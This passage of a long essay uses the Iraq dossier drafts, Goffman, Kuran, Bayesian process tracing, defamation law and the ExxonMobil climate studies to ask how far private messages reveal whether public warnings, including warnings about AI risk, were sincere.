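| 9 September | Secret JIC assessment | Intelligence "indicates" that production is taking place |
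| 10–11 September | Draft dossier | Iraq has stocks, some of them "probably from more recent production" |
| 16 September | Draft dossier | Intelligence "allows us to judge" that Iraq "has continued to produce" agents |
| 24 September | Blair's foreword to the dossier | He believes the intelligence has established continued production "beyond doubt" |
| 28 October | Secret JIC assessment | Intelligence "indicates" production |

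In British intelligence usage, "judge" is stronger than "indicates". The drafters also removed "probably" and made production the first of thirteen points in the summary.

An honest explanation is that a significant new report arrived and the drafters took account of it. This would be hard to refute if the record stopped on 16 September. But on 17 September a DIS official objected that the wording on chemical agents was too strong, writing that "'has probably' would be as far as I would go". The drafters had just removed almost exactly that qualification. The same official called the word "confirms", used elsewhere in the draft, "totally inappropriate".

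The objection does not prove bad faith, because the DIS analysts had not seen Report X. MI6 claimed that this new intelligence supported the firmer wording but was too sensitive to show them. Tony Cragg, the deputy head of the DIS, overruled the analysts on that basis, and Jones put his concerns in writing. Herring and Robinson suspect that officials withheld the report because the experts would have dismissed it as too thin, but admit they can't prove it. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the experts should have seen the report.

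The October assessment is harder to explain because in it the JIC went back to "indicates". If Report X was good enough to justify "judge" for the public, it should also have justified it for the ministers and officials who read the JIC's secret papers. Even if MI6 was keeping Report X to a small circle to protect the source, changing one verb in a secret assessment would have revealed no more than changing it in a published one. The drafters most likely thought the report was good enough for persuading the public but not for a formal assessment. This is Herring and Robinson's best evidence that the overstatement was deliberate. They think the drafters hoped the promised material would arrive in time to justify the stronger words, and "gambled that deception would become vindication". MI6 withdrew the report after the war.

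According to the inquiry's description of Report X, its source also said that about two weeks earlier the regime had ordered its factories to stop production and store the remaining material, in preparation for weapons inspectors. Herring and Robinson could not have known this. Dearlove mentioned it to Scarlett on the telephone, yet Blair told Parliament on 24 September that Iraq "continues to produce chemical agent". A pause to fool inspectors would not have made Iraq harmless, but it was in the report the drafters were relying on, and the public did not hear about it.

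The papers are weaker evidence of Blair's state of mind. An intelligence judgement is a statement of probability, so "beyond doubt" was wrong whatever he thought. Herring and Robinson could not decide whether he was lying or had persuaded himself that the promised evidence would come. Lord Butler, who led an official review of the intelligence in 2004, said in 2007 that Blair sincerely believed the weapons existed but was "disingenuous" about how conclusive the intelligence was. The Iraq Inquiry did not question Blair's belief, but it noted that he had deliberately written about what he believed rather than what the JIC had judged, which suggests that he or his staff saw a difference between the two. However, Downing Street showed the foreword to Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, and expected the JIC to raise any concerns. That would have been risky if the plan was to lie about the JIC's findings.

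### The case against deliberate deception

Several official inquiries have rejected the charge of deliberate deception or declined to make it. Hutton found in January 2004 that the JIC had fully approved the dossier and that it contained nothing its authors knew or believed to be false. But he was examining allegations broadcast by the BBC, including that the government had probably known one of its claims was wrong. He expressly did not consider whether the intelligence was reliable.

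Butler was more critical. His review found that the dossier left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was, an omission he called "a serious weakness". He nevertheless concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. Herring and Robinson seem right to say that this contradicts his finding that Report X led to a stronger assessment of chemical weapons production than the available intelligence justified.

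The Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016 that it had seen no evidence that Downing Street "improperly influenced the text", but found that the government had designed the dossier to "make the case" for action. Sir John Chilcot said in a speech quoted by Business Insider's *CHILCOT* that the government had presented its judgements "with a certainty that was not justified". The inquiry therefore agreed with Herring and Robinson that the dossier was overstated, but not that anyone had intended to deceive. One of its recommendations suggests that it thought overstatement could be innocent, since it urged governments to avoid "unwittingly crossing the line from supposition to certainty", which people can do by repeating received wisdom until it sounds like fact.

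Scholars have defended some or all of the drafters on other grounds. James Humphreys argued in 2005 that the dossier was a legitimate way to explain the government's view, and that its use of spin was not exceptional. That may well be true, but a common practice can still mislead people. John Morrison, writing in 2011, thought the intelligence services had "unconsciously exaggerated" Iraq's capabilities. This is a better explanation for the general belief that Iraq had weapons than for the deletion of "probably", because somebody had to choose to delete that word. Morrison put most of the blame on Blair for misusing the intelligence.

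Strong (2017), in *Public opinion, legitimacy and Tony Blair's war in Iraq*, argues that ministers did not lie about what they believed, but were wrong and failed to tell the public how weak the evidence was. This account is close to Herring and Robinson's, although it seems to rebut it. Herring and Robinson use "deception through omission" to mean withholding the weakness of the evidence in order to be more persuasive. The remaining dispute is whether ministers withheld it on purpose.

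### Was it groupthink?

Groupthink would be the most natural innocent explanation for the edits, but Herring and Robinson say they found no evidence of it. They add that nobody has claimed, then or since, that the edits were meant to correct overly cautious drafts. Part of this argument depends on the absence of documents, which is evidence only if sincere drafters would have written them. People seldom write memos to explain an assumption that everyone around them shares. We would expect groupthink to leave a record in which nobody asked whether the assumption might be false.

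Merrill's *Intelligence failures* quotes the Iraq Inquiry's conclusion that "at no stage" did anyone consider the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have weapons of mass destruction. The inquiry described an "ingrained belief" in the weapons going back to 1991, and found that officials did not take Iraq's denials seriously. It also records that even in March 2003, the Joint Intelligence Committee's private view was that Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons.

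Herring and Robinson could fairly answer that this concerns a different belief. They accept that Western analysts wrongly thought Iraq had some weapons, but they claim that the people producing the dossier knew the *intelligence* was neither conclusive nor very alarming. Their evidence for this includes explicit statements, not only silence. Williams wrote that there was no killer fact, a press officer called the evidence circumstantial, and DIS analysts objected in detail.

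But they go too far in saying that "all of those leading its production" understood how large the gulf was. According to Campbell's diary, Blair found the draft "pretty compelling stuff" on 11 September. After the briefing on Report X the next day, Campbell wrote that what was going on in Iraq was "really bad and getting worse". Campbell chose to publish his diary, so it is not neutral evidence. But Blair also told his staff in a note on 15 September that the JIC's advice was "sufficiently persuasive", and that they needed to make the case for tough inspections, not to claim that Saddam was about to attack. Blair appears to have been more impressed by the intelligence than the specialists were. The evidence of deliberate overstatement is therefore stronger against the people who handled the wording than against him.

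### What a history of drafts can establish

Drafts can show whether anyone acted on the thought expressed in a damning quotation, and whether the evidence had changed in the meantime. The claims about mobile laboratories are a useful test, because Report X cannot explain them. The JIC's assessment of 9 September stated only that intelligence indicated Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. By 16 September the drafters were also presenting this as a judgement, although Herring and Robinson could find no new intelligence on the subject in between. The change came in a week when people around Scarlett were asking for a stronger document, and no one has produced an evidential reason for it, though someone may have reread the old reports more generously.

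Reading the full set of drafts also helps to avoid selecting only the changes that fit an accusation. The New Statesman (2008) reported that Williams had written a draft saying Iraq had "acquired" uranium, while earlier versions said only that it had "sought" it. Scarlett's draft said "purchased". On 17 September Campbell asked whether they could say that Saddam had "secured" uranium from Africa, but the published dossier went back to "sought". Scarlett also refused to restore a claim about an improvised nuclear device because there was no intelligence to support it. Drafters willing to print whatever helped the case would be unlikely to have weakened one of its most frightening claims.

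Similar wording in two drafts does not prove that one writer copied the other. Critics noticed that Williams's wording on mobile laboratories resembled the published version, and concluded that a press officer had written part of what the public took for intelligence. The New Statesman reported that the Information Tribunal, which ruled on the release of his draft, found parts of the two texts alike, but not enough to conclude easily that either writer had worked from the other's text. Both could have worked from the same earlier paper.

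The drafts also don't show who wanted "probably" removed. Herring and Robinson leave three possibilities open. Dearlove may have encouraged the use of Report X, everyone involved may have agreed to it, or Blair or Campbell may have pressed for it until Dearlove gave way. The decision probably followed from the meeting of 12 September, and Campbell's diary is the fullest published account of what people said there.

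## How much does a private statement prove about what someone believes?

The case against the drafters of the Iraq dossier depends on emails, minutes and a diary, and on the assumption that people write more honestly when the public isn't reading. They often do, but they also have reasons to slant what they tell colleagues, friends and even themselves. Outsiders also usually see only the messages that somebody chose to look for or hand over.

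### Are people more sincere in private?

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self* (1956), compared social life to the theatre. People perform in a front region, such as a hotel dining room, and prepare in a back region (backstage), such as the kitchen. He defined the back region as a place where people knowingly contradict the impression they give out front, and do so "as a matter of course". One of his examples comes from George Orwell, who saw an assistant head waiter stop at the dining-room door to scream at an apprentice over a broken bottle of wine, then bow to a customer ten seconds later.

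Leaked messages show what someone said in private, which may not be what they believe. Goffman expressly declined to claim that talk behind the scenes reflects reality any better than the official version does. He claimed only that people typically take part in both. A waiter's rage in the kitchen shows that his bow to diners is a performance, but the rage may be one too, if he wants the kitchen staff to fear him.

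In Goffman's account, people stay partly on guard backstage because they want their teammates to think them loyal and disciplined. They also keep up one another's morale by insisting that the performance will go well, or that it went better than it did. Some get so used to their public role that relaxing backstage becomes a performance too.

Goffman also noticed that people who treat customers respectfully to their faces regularly ridicule them afterwards. In one study he cites, shop assistants passed quiet moments with a game called "customer", in which one played the saleswoman and another played a woman looking for a dress. Goffman thought this kind of mockery kept up solidarity and had little to do with what anyone felt about the customer. If an AI executive warned a group of senators about catastrophic risk and then called them idiots in a private chat, the insult would therefore be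 poor evidence about whether the executive believed the warning. Jokes pose a similar problem. Goffman expected team members to make ironic remarks that reject the official line "while seriously accepting it", so a sincere lobbyist might text a colleague "off to scare Congress again" just as an insincere one might.

The economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, his term for hiding one's real views because of social pressure. According to the definition quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a private preference is what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures", and falsification means choosing to express something different in public. On Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence*, Kuran discussed Turkey's ban on headscarves in state jobs. Some people saw that the ban was building up resentment that might explode, but kept quiet because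 objecting would have made them look anti-Western.

Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book on the subject, explains the theory using policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone whose ideal policy is 30 gets "intrinsic utility" if society chooses 30, "expressive utility" from saying 30, and "reputational utility" from saying whatever gets the best reaction from others. That depends on who is listening, and colleagues can exert as much pressure as the public. Kuran's theory is mainly about what people want, but he adds that people who fake a preference usually have to misrepresent what they know as well to be believed.

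Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and tells journalists so. If the researcher's colleagues regard anything under 50% as naive, the researcher may say 30% at lunch. Someone who read a transcript of the lunch and assumed the researcher was being sincere there would wrongly conclude that the researcher had played down the danger in public. At a company where the subject is embarrassing, the same researcher might laugh off the risk at lunch, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the researcher had exaggerated it in public.

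It is hard to find any setting where an audience can't influence what people say. Researchers at Northwestern University held confidential interviews with 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan. According to Econlib, 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. One commenter on the article asked whether that answer might itself be preference falsification, which is a fair question because the students were still speaking to an interviewer.

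### Private motives to mislead

People write many private messages to get something from the recipient. A founder trying to hire an engineer may write that the next five years will decide the fate of humanity. A manager who wants to release a product by Friday may tell the team that the risks are tiny. Applicants to a foundation that worries about AI have a reason to sound worried, and founders pitching to an investor have a reason to sound excited. All of them may mean what they write, but they would have a reason to write it even if they didn't.

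A private statement is stronger evidence of what the writer believes when it goes against what the recipient wants to hear. If the recipient wants to hear alarm, private alarm is weak evidence that the writer is sincere, while private doubt is strong evidence that the doubt is real. If the recipient wants reassurance, private alarm is the stronger evidence.

Some people also write private messages with a leak or a lawsuit in mind. "As you know, safety has always been my first concern" makes more sense as a message to a future judge or journalist than to a close colleague, who would already know it. People who expect disclosure may also move their frank conversations to the telephone, so that they leave behind only emails they don't mind strangers reading.

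The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman argue in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017) that when a source states X, the evidence is the fact that this source stated X, not X itself. In their example, a president's adviser tells a researcher that Congress agreed to negotiate over pensions after the president appealed to the public. If the appeal did persuade Congress, the adviser has little reason to say anything else. But if the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislators, the adviser might well tell the same story. With a private message, one should likewise ask whether an insincere person would also have sent it to that particular reader.

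### Which documents are the best evidence?

| Document | Audience | Possible motives to mislead | Expected disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | The writer, and perhaps posterity | Self-justification, or a better story | Low, unless the writer plans to publish |
| Message to a friend | One trusted person | Joking, venting, showing off | Low, though a lawsuit can expose it |
| All-staff memo | Everyone at the organization | Morale, unity, keeping staff | High |
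| Lobbying paper | Officials or legislators | Getting a favourable rule | Moderate, and higher where disclosure laws apply |
| Sworn testimony | Lawyers, a judge, perhaps a jury | Winning the case, avoiding blame | High |

Of these sources, a serious message to a trusted friend is usually the best evidence of whether someone doubted their own public claim, and a diary is almost as good. Sworn testimony comes next, then the all-staff memo, and the lobbying paper last.

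Even a diarist may write for an audience, so a diary is not necessarily the strongest evidence of belief. Goffman thought that a performer can become their own audience, and may then have to conceal discreditable facts from themselves. People can also behave as though an imagined observer were watching. A diarist who wants to be a responsible scientist may leave out the evening when the whole danger seemed absurd. Some diarists intend to publish, as Alastair Campbell did. The main strength of a diary, if nobody has edited it since, is that its author wrote each entry without knowing how things would turn out.

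Sworn testimony is hard to rank as evidence. Lying under oath is a crime, and an opposing lawyer can confront the witness with documents. But the witness has usually prepared with lawyers, knows which answers would do damage, and may be describing events from years ago. "I don't recall" is also very hard to disprove. Testimony is therefore strong evidence when witnesses admit something that hurts them, but their denials prove little.

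The same principle can reverse the ranking for other documents. If a chief executive told 3,000 employees in a memo that the company's best-known warning had been overdone, that would be better evidence than a sarcastic text to a friend, because the admission would be embarrassing and likely to leak. A lobbying paper is excellent evidence of what an organization asked for, but it uses arguments chosen to persuade legislators, which may not be the ones that persuaded the organization.

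### What one email does to the odds

Suppose that an investigator finds an email in which a speaker seems to doubt their own public warning. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to work out how much this should change the investigator's mind:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds, before the email was found, that the speaker exaggerates on purpose. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding such an email if the speaker exaggerates on purpose, divided by the probability of finding it if they don't. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the email into account.

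Say the prior odds of deliberate exaggeration are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The investigator thinks that 30% of deliberate exaggerators would have written an email like this, but only 5% of other people would have. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, which is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

The email has tripled the probability of deliberate exaggeration, but there is still a 40% chance that the speaker did not deliberately exaggerate. The result also depends heavily on the prior odds. The same email leads to a probability of about 6% if the prior odds are 1 to 99, and 86% if they are even. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the email is as evidence and still disagree about whether its writer deliberately exaggerated. Fairfield and Charman suggest that in such cases researchers can report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply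 their own prior odds.

They also warn against comparing a hypothesis only with its negation, because a claim can be false in many ways. A suspect's glove at a murder scene proves little if the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but it proves a lot if the only other suspect is a stranger. Similarly, the email would prove less if the speaker had sent it to a colleague who was too frightened to sleep. Perhaps 20% of sincere people would write "honestly, I doubt it will happen" in that situation. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 6 to 1.5, and the final probability would be only 27%.

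A second email with a ratio of 6 would raise the original 60% to 90% only if it added evidence beyond the first. If both come from the same conversation, anybody who wrote one would probably have written the other, so the second has a ratio close to 1 and would barely change the 60%.

These numbers are the investigator's guesses, since nobody has surveyed deliberate exaggerators about their email habits. Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". But Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's view that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgements researchers had to make anyway. Anyone who calls an email damning has already decided that sincere people seldom write such things, and the arithmetic shows how rare such emails would have to be to justify that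 conclusion.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit for loudness, so that each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 10 decibels. A ratio of 6 is about 8 decibels, which is a noticeable amount of evidence. They suggest calling evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, which few emails would come close to reaching.

### What changes when an opponent chooses the email

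In practice, damaging emails usually become public because a litigant or a journalist went looking for them, whereas the investigator in the example so far came across the email by chance.

Suppose that an opponent searches 10,000 of a speaker's messages for lines that look damning. Such a line turns up in 0.05% of a sincere person's messages, through jokes, bad moods and careless wording, and in 0.3% of an insincere person's. Suppose also that each message is independent of the others. If someone picked one message at random and it contained such a line, the likelihood ratio would be 0.3 divided by 0.05, which is 6 again. But the opponent reads all of them, and the chance of finding at least one such line is:

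- for a sincere person, 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or about 99.3%
- for an insincere person, 1 − 0.997^10,000, or almost exactly 100%

The ratio between these is about 1.007, so finding the line raises the probability of deliberate exaggeration from the original 20% to about 20.1%. The same line can triple that probability or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how somebody found it.

The number of such lines is far more informative. The opponent should expect to find about 5 if the speaker is sincere and about 30 if not. Finding exactly 5 would be more than nine million times more likely if the speaker is sincere, and finding exactly 30 would be about three trillion times more likely if the speaker is insincere. A count of about 14 would be equally likely either way. These ratios are too large to take literally, because they assume that the messages are independent and that the two rates are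 known. A sincere person may write ten damning lines in a row during one terrible week. Even so, a damning quotation is easier to judge when the reader knows how many others there were and how many messages the opponent read.

Opponents seldom say how many such private statements they have. A reader who sees only one can sometimes guess that there are few others, since an opponent with thirty would probably publish more than one. But a journalist may be short of space, and a lawyer may be saving the rest for trial.

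Ambiguous remarks lose nearly all their force as evidence when an opponent has searched for them, but explicit admissions keep most of theirs because sincere people almost never write them. Suppose a line as explicit as "I don't believe any of this, but it's great for fundraising" appears in one in 10 million of a sincere person's messages and one in 10,000 of an insincere person's. A search of 10,000 messages would then find such a line with a probability of about 0.1% if the speaker is sincere and 63% if not. Finding one is therefore about 630 times as likely if the speaker is insincere, which raises a 20% probability of insincerity to more than 99%.

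The same selection effect can favour the speaker. A company that publishes its own emails to defend itself will choose the ones that match its public statements. Sincere companies and most insincere ones could easily fill a page with such emails, so publishing them proves almost nothing. Leakers also choose what to release. An employee who resigned in anger may copy the worst messages and leave behind the ones that explain them.

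### When is finding nothing informative?

TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there isn't any. The evidence is strong because a hand can explore the whole pocket and coins are easy to recognise.

A search through all 10,000 messages is similar. The probability that the opponent finds no damning line is only about 0.7% even if the person is sincere, but it is less than one in a trillion if the person is insincere. Finding none would therefore be powerful evidence of sincerity, although it might also mean that both assumed rates were too high.

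Now suppose the opponent could obtain only 100 messages. The chance of finding nothing is 95% for a sincere person and 74% for an insincere one, so an empty result lowers the probability of deliberate exaggeration only from 20% to about 16%. If the speaker discusses delicate subjects only by telephone, even a complete set of emails may reveal nothing. Records of most of Blair's calls with Straw are missing, for example, so the lack of a written admission in the Iraq files is a weak defence. An empty result also doesn't help the speaker's case if the speaker chose which messages to release, because anyone would leave out the damaging ones.

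### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Researchers who prefer to avoid numbers often use four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described in 1997. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) classifies them by whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient, both or neither.

Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing does not confirm it. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer has been killed by a blow to the head. One suspect had a potential murder weapon. If he hadn't, the case against him would have been seriously weakened, but many innocent people own something that could kill. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis, while failing only weakens it somewhat. A doubly decisive test confirms a hypothesis that passes and eliminates one that fails. A straw-in-the-wind test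 only makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible.

Each test corresponds to a pair of probabilities. The figures below are invented, and start from the same 20% probability of deliberate exaggeration.

| Test | Possible evidence | Chance of finding it if the exaggeration is deliberate | Chance if not | 20% becomes, if found | 20% becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A memo on getting press coverage for a warning | 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
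| Hoop | Proof that the speaker had read the evidence against the claim | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | A message to a friend admitting that the claim is false | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Doubly decisive | Disbelief recorded in a complete and candid diary | 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

Failing a hoop test is strong evidence against deliberate exaggeration, because deliberate exaggerators almost always pass. A minister whose aide had deleted "probably" from a report without telling anyone would fail the hoop test in the table. Finding a smoking gun is strong evidence of deliberate exaggeration, because honest people almost never leave one. Not finding one is only weak evidence of honesty, since most people who mislead the public don't admit it in writing to their friends.

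Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, because the same clue can count as a different test under different assumptions. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories, since the strength of evidence is always a matter of degree. They point to an example of a smoking gun in which the two probabilities are 20% and 5%, a ratio of only 4, which they think is too weak to deserve the name. They seem right, and calling a single quotation a smoking gun does lead people to overrate it. But the names are a useful reminder that finding a piece of evidence can matter much more, or much less, than not finding it.

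Weak evidence can also accumulate, as Collier notes. Ten independent straws in the wind like the one in the table would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 9, which would raise a probability of 20% to 70%. This calculation only holds if whoever collected them also reported the ones that pointed the other way.

### Changed minds and divided organizations

An email's age can also affect the likelihood ratio. The email in the first example had a ratio of 6 because only 5% of people who were not deliberately exaggerating would have written it. If it was written a year before the public warning, the investigator also has to count people who doubted the danger then but had become convinced by the time of the warning. That might raise the 5% to 15%, which would lower the ratio to 2 and the final probability from 60% to 33%.

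If new evidence really changed the speaker's mind, their private messages should become more alarmed at around the same time as their public statements, and perhaps mention the evidence. It is more suspicious if the public statements change just before a funding round while the private ones stay the same.

Later recollections are less reliable than documents from the time. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) argues that before the revolutions of 1989, East Europeans hid their hostility to their governments so well that they "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. He has also observed that a successful revolution gives people who were content with the old regime a reason to pretend that they had always opposed it. Something similar could happen with AI. Some former employees will remember having doubted the warnings if those come to look foolish, or having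 been worried if there is a disaster.

Likelihood ratios also show why one employee's doubts are poor evidence of what a chief executive believes. If 5% of a company's 2,000 employees privately think its warnings are overblown, a leaker could easily find a message from one of those 100 sceptics. Such a message would be about as likely to exist whether or not the chief executive was sincere. It would become relevant if the chief executive had read it, or if the warning cited the sceptic's own research.

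Apparent agreement can also mislead. Goffman quotes an account of civil servants at Cabinet committees who would never directly oppose their own minister and, on the rare occasions when they disagreed, stayed away from the meeting. The minutes would not show the disagreement. He also noted that people trust accounts that seem to agree independently, so a team may hide that its members worked out their story together. Ten similar emails from one department may therefore be little stronger as evidence than one.

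### How courts infer what someone knew

Courts regularly have to decide what someone believed, as in American defamation cases. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue over a false statement about their official conduct must show that the defendant knew it was false or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. The Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), it explained that recklessness means the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement's truth. That standard is close to Herring and Robinson's definition of lying.

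Defendants rarely admit to doubting their public statements, so plaintiffs look for evidence of doubt in private messages, as the voting-machine company Dominion did when it sued Fox News. They obtain the messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They can also hold depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before the trial. The jury then considers who sent each message, what the sender had read by then, and whether the sender had any control over the public statement.

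This process deals with some selection effects better than a leak does. The plaintiff's lawyers will quote the worst lines, but the defence has the same files and can show the jury the surrounding messages. If a federal judge finds that a party destroyed electronic messages to keep them from the other side, the judge may also tell the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable to that party.

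A legal finding still differs from a historical one. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff needs only to show that a claim is more likely than not, so a probability of 60% would be enough. Plaintiffs who have to prove knowledge or recklessness under *Sullivan* must meet the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A verdict for the defendant does not establish that the defendant was sincere, because the plaintiff may have had too little evidence. Defendants can also lose because they were reckless, even if they did not know the statement was false. Many cases settle before a verdict.

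Historians can draw a conclusion they are only 60% sure of, use evidence that a court would exclude, and change their minds when an archive opens. But they cannot force anyone to hand over documents, so much of what they know about private beliefs comes from records that a court, an official inquiry or a leaker has already made public.

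## What happened when whole archives were compared with public claims?

In three well-known disputes, outsiders obtained enough private records to compare them with years of public claims. Researchers studying the oil company ExxonMobil concluded that it had played down the danger of climate change. Critics of climate scientists thought stolen emails proved that the scientists had exaggerated the same danger. A voting-machine company used internal Fox News messages to argue that people at the network privately disbelieved its stories of a stolen election. None of these outsiders published a complete archive, so it matters who chose the documents and how.

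### Counting ExxonMobil's statements

In 2015 journalists at InsideClimate News published internal papers showing that Exxon's scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. The company answered that its accusers relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements", and challenged the public to read the documents and "make up your own mind". In a press release that October, ExxonMobil (2015) pointed out that its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on climate and helped write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body.

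Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, took up the challenge with content analysis, a method in which researchers sort texts into categories by written rules and then count them. Someone who argues from quotations can ignore an inconvenient document, but a coder has to label it like all the others. Their sample of 187 documents contained 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 "advertorials". These were paid advertisements, laid out like opinion pieces, that Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in the New York Times. (Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999.)

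The coding of each document went as follows.

1. The coder marked every passage that bore on the cause of global warming. A passage could acknowledge that people were causing it, express doubt, or take no position. Acknowledgement could be implicit, for example in a paper that simply assumed that greenhouse gas emissions cause warming.
2. The coder then excused any doubt that had been reasonable at the time. Doubt that the world was warming counted as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that people were the cause counted as reasonable up to 1995. Those are the years in which the IPCC first reached each conclusion.
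3. The remaining marks determined one label for the whole document: "acknowledge", "acknowledge and doubt", "reasonable doubt", "doubt" or "no position".

Supran and Oreskes used similar rules to code whether a document treated warming as serious and whether it doubted that the problem could be solved. One of them coded all the documents. To check the results, both independently coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on 89% of the overall labels for the cause of warming. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.85.

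| Type of document | Number | Acknowledge that warming is real and human-caused | Doubt that it is serious | Doubt that it is solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 83% | 30% | 3% |
| Internal papers | 32 | 80% | 18% | 9% |
| Other publications | 47 | 66% | 41% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% | 62% | 64% |

Only the last column of percentages includes documents that took no position. Of the 26 advertorials that took a position on the cause of warming, 21 expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public. They did not accuse the company of suppressing research, and they credited its scientists with advancing the field.

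The 80% figure for internal papers depends heavily on the second step, the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% of the internal papers that took a position purely acknowledged human-caused warming, while 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 22% only doubted. For example, a 1982 briefing for Exxon's managers stated that there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but also gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1 °C, so either side could quote it truthfully. The allowance is a fair way to judge whether a doubt was honest, but it makes the company look more certain in private than it was.

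The gap remains even without the allowance, with 14 of 18 internal papers acknowledging human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 5 of 26 advertorials. Most of what the company left out of its advertisements was the other side of its internal discussion, which fits Herring and Robinson's definition of omission better than their definition of lying.

Timing is a bigger problem, because all but two of the internal papers date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. A doubt expressed in 1997 does not contradict a memo from 1982 if the writer had changed their mind, though it would be strange to become less sure as the evidence got stronger. Supran and Oreskes answer this by comparing the advertorials with papers that the company's researchers published in the same years, and the two do conflict. But those papers were public, and they had far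 fewer readers than the advertorials. Other authors had cited a typical peer-reviewed paper in the sample only 21 times. The comparison shows that ExxonMobil gave scientists and newspaper readers different impressions, but it does not show what the executives who approved the advertisements believed.

Company plans from 1988 and 1989 provide some direct evidence of intention. They proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. This makes it unlikely that the emphasis on uncertainty in the advertisements was an accident, though an executive who sincerely thought the science was shaky could also have written the plans.

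### Two companies and two biased coders

ExxonMobil first replied that a few sentences in two advertorials undercut the whole analysis. Oreskes and Supran (2017) answered in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* that both advertorials were already in the sample, and that singling them out was the kind of cherry-picking the company complained about.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, made two better objections: that the study covered less than 3% of the advertorials in the New York Times, and that it obscured the fact that Exxon and Mobil had been separate companies. Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate, so only a small share could be relevant.

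Supran and Oreskes searched again for *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), screening 1,448 advertisements and coding the 267 that might be relevant. They now had 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming, and 28 of these (72%) expressed doubt, down from 81% in the first study. Across all years, 51% expressed doubt, because later advertorials mostly acknowledged the problem, though nearly always implicitly. The original finding therefore held up in a somewhat weaker form.

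Swarup's point about the two companies is harder to dismiss, because a gap between private and public statements is evidence of deception only if the same company made both. Before the merger, Exxon wrote most of the internal papers and Mobil bought the advertorials. If an Exxon memo contradicts a Mobil advertisement, neither company has contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes argue that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both, which may be true morally or legally but does not help establish what anyone believed.

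Their evidence about each company separately is more useful. Between 2000 and 2004, after the merger, 12 of the 16 advertorials that took a position still expressed doubt. Mobil's own internal status report of 1983 had warned that melting ice could flood many coastal cities if the estimates of warming were right, though it noted considerable uncertainty. Mobil also helped to write a 1995 primer for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, that rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil told readers in an advertorial that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". This is probably the best example in the whole collection of a gap between private and public statements, because both came from the same company, on the same subject, at roughly the same time. The example is imperfect, though, because someone can reject the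 contrarians' arguments and still be unsure how large the human contribution is.

Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, criticized the coding in a review that ExxonMobil commissioned and filed in a Texas court in March 2018. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she argued that coders should not know what a study is trying to show, and that these were "as non-blind as could be imagined". The investigators had done the coding themselves, and two years earlier Oreskes had written on Twitter, "Did Exxon deliberately mislead the public on climate change? Hello. Of course they did!" Neuendorf also objected that the coders had used context from outside the documents, and that counting statements cannot show how they affected readers. She concluded that the study had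 "numerous fundamental and fatal flaws", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*.

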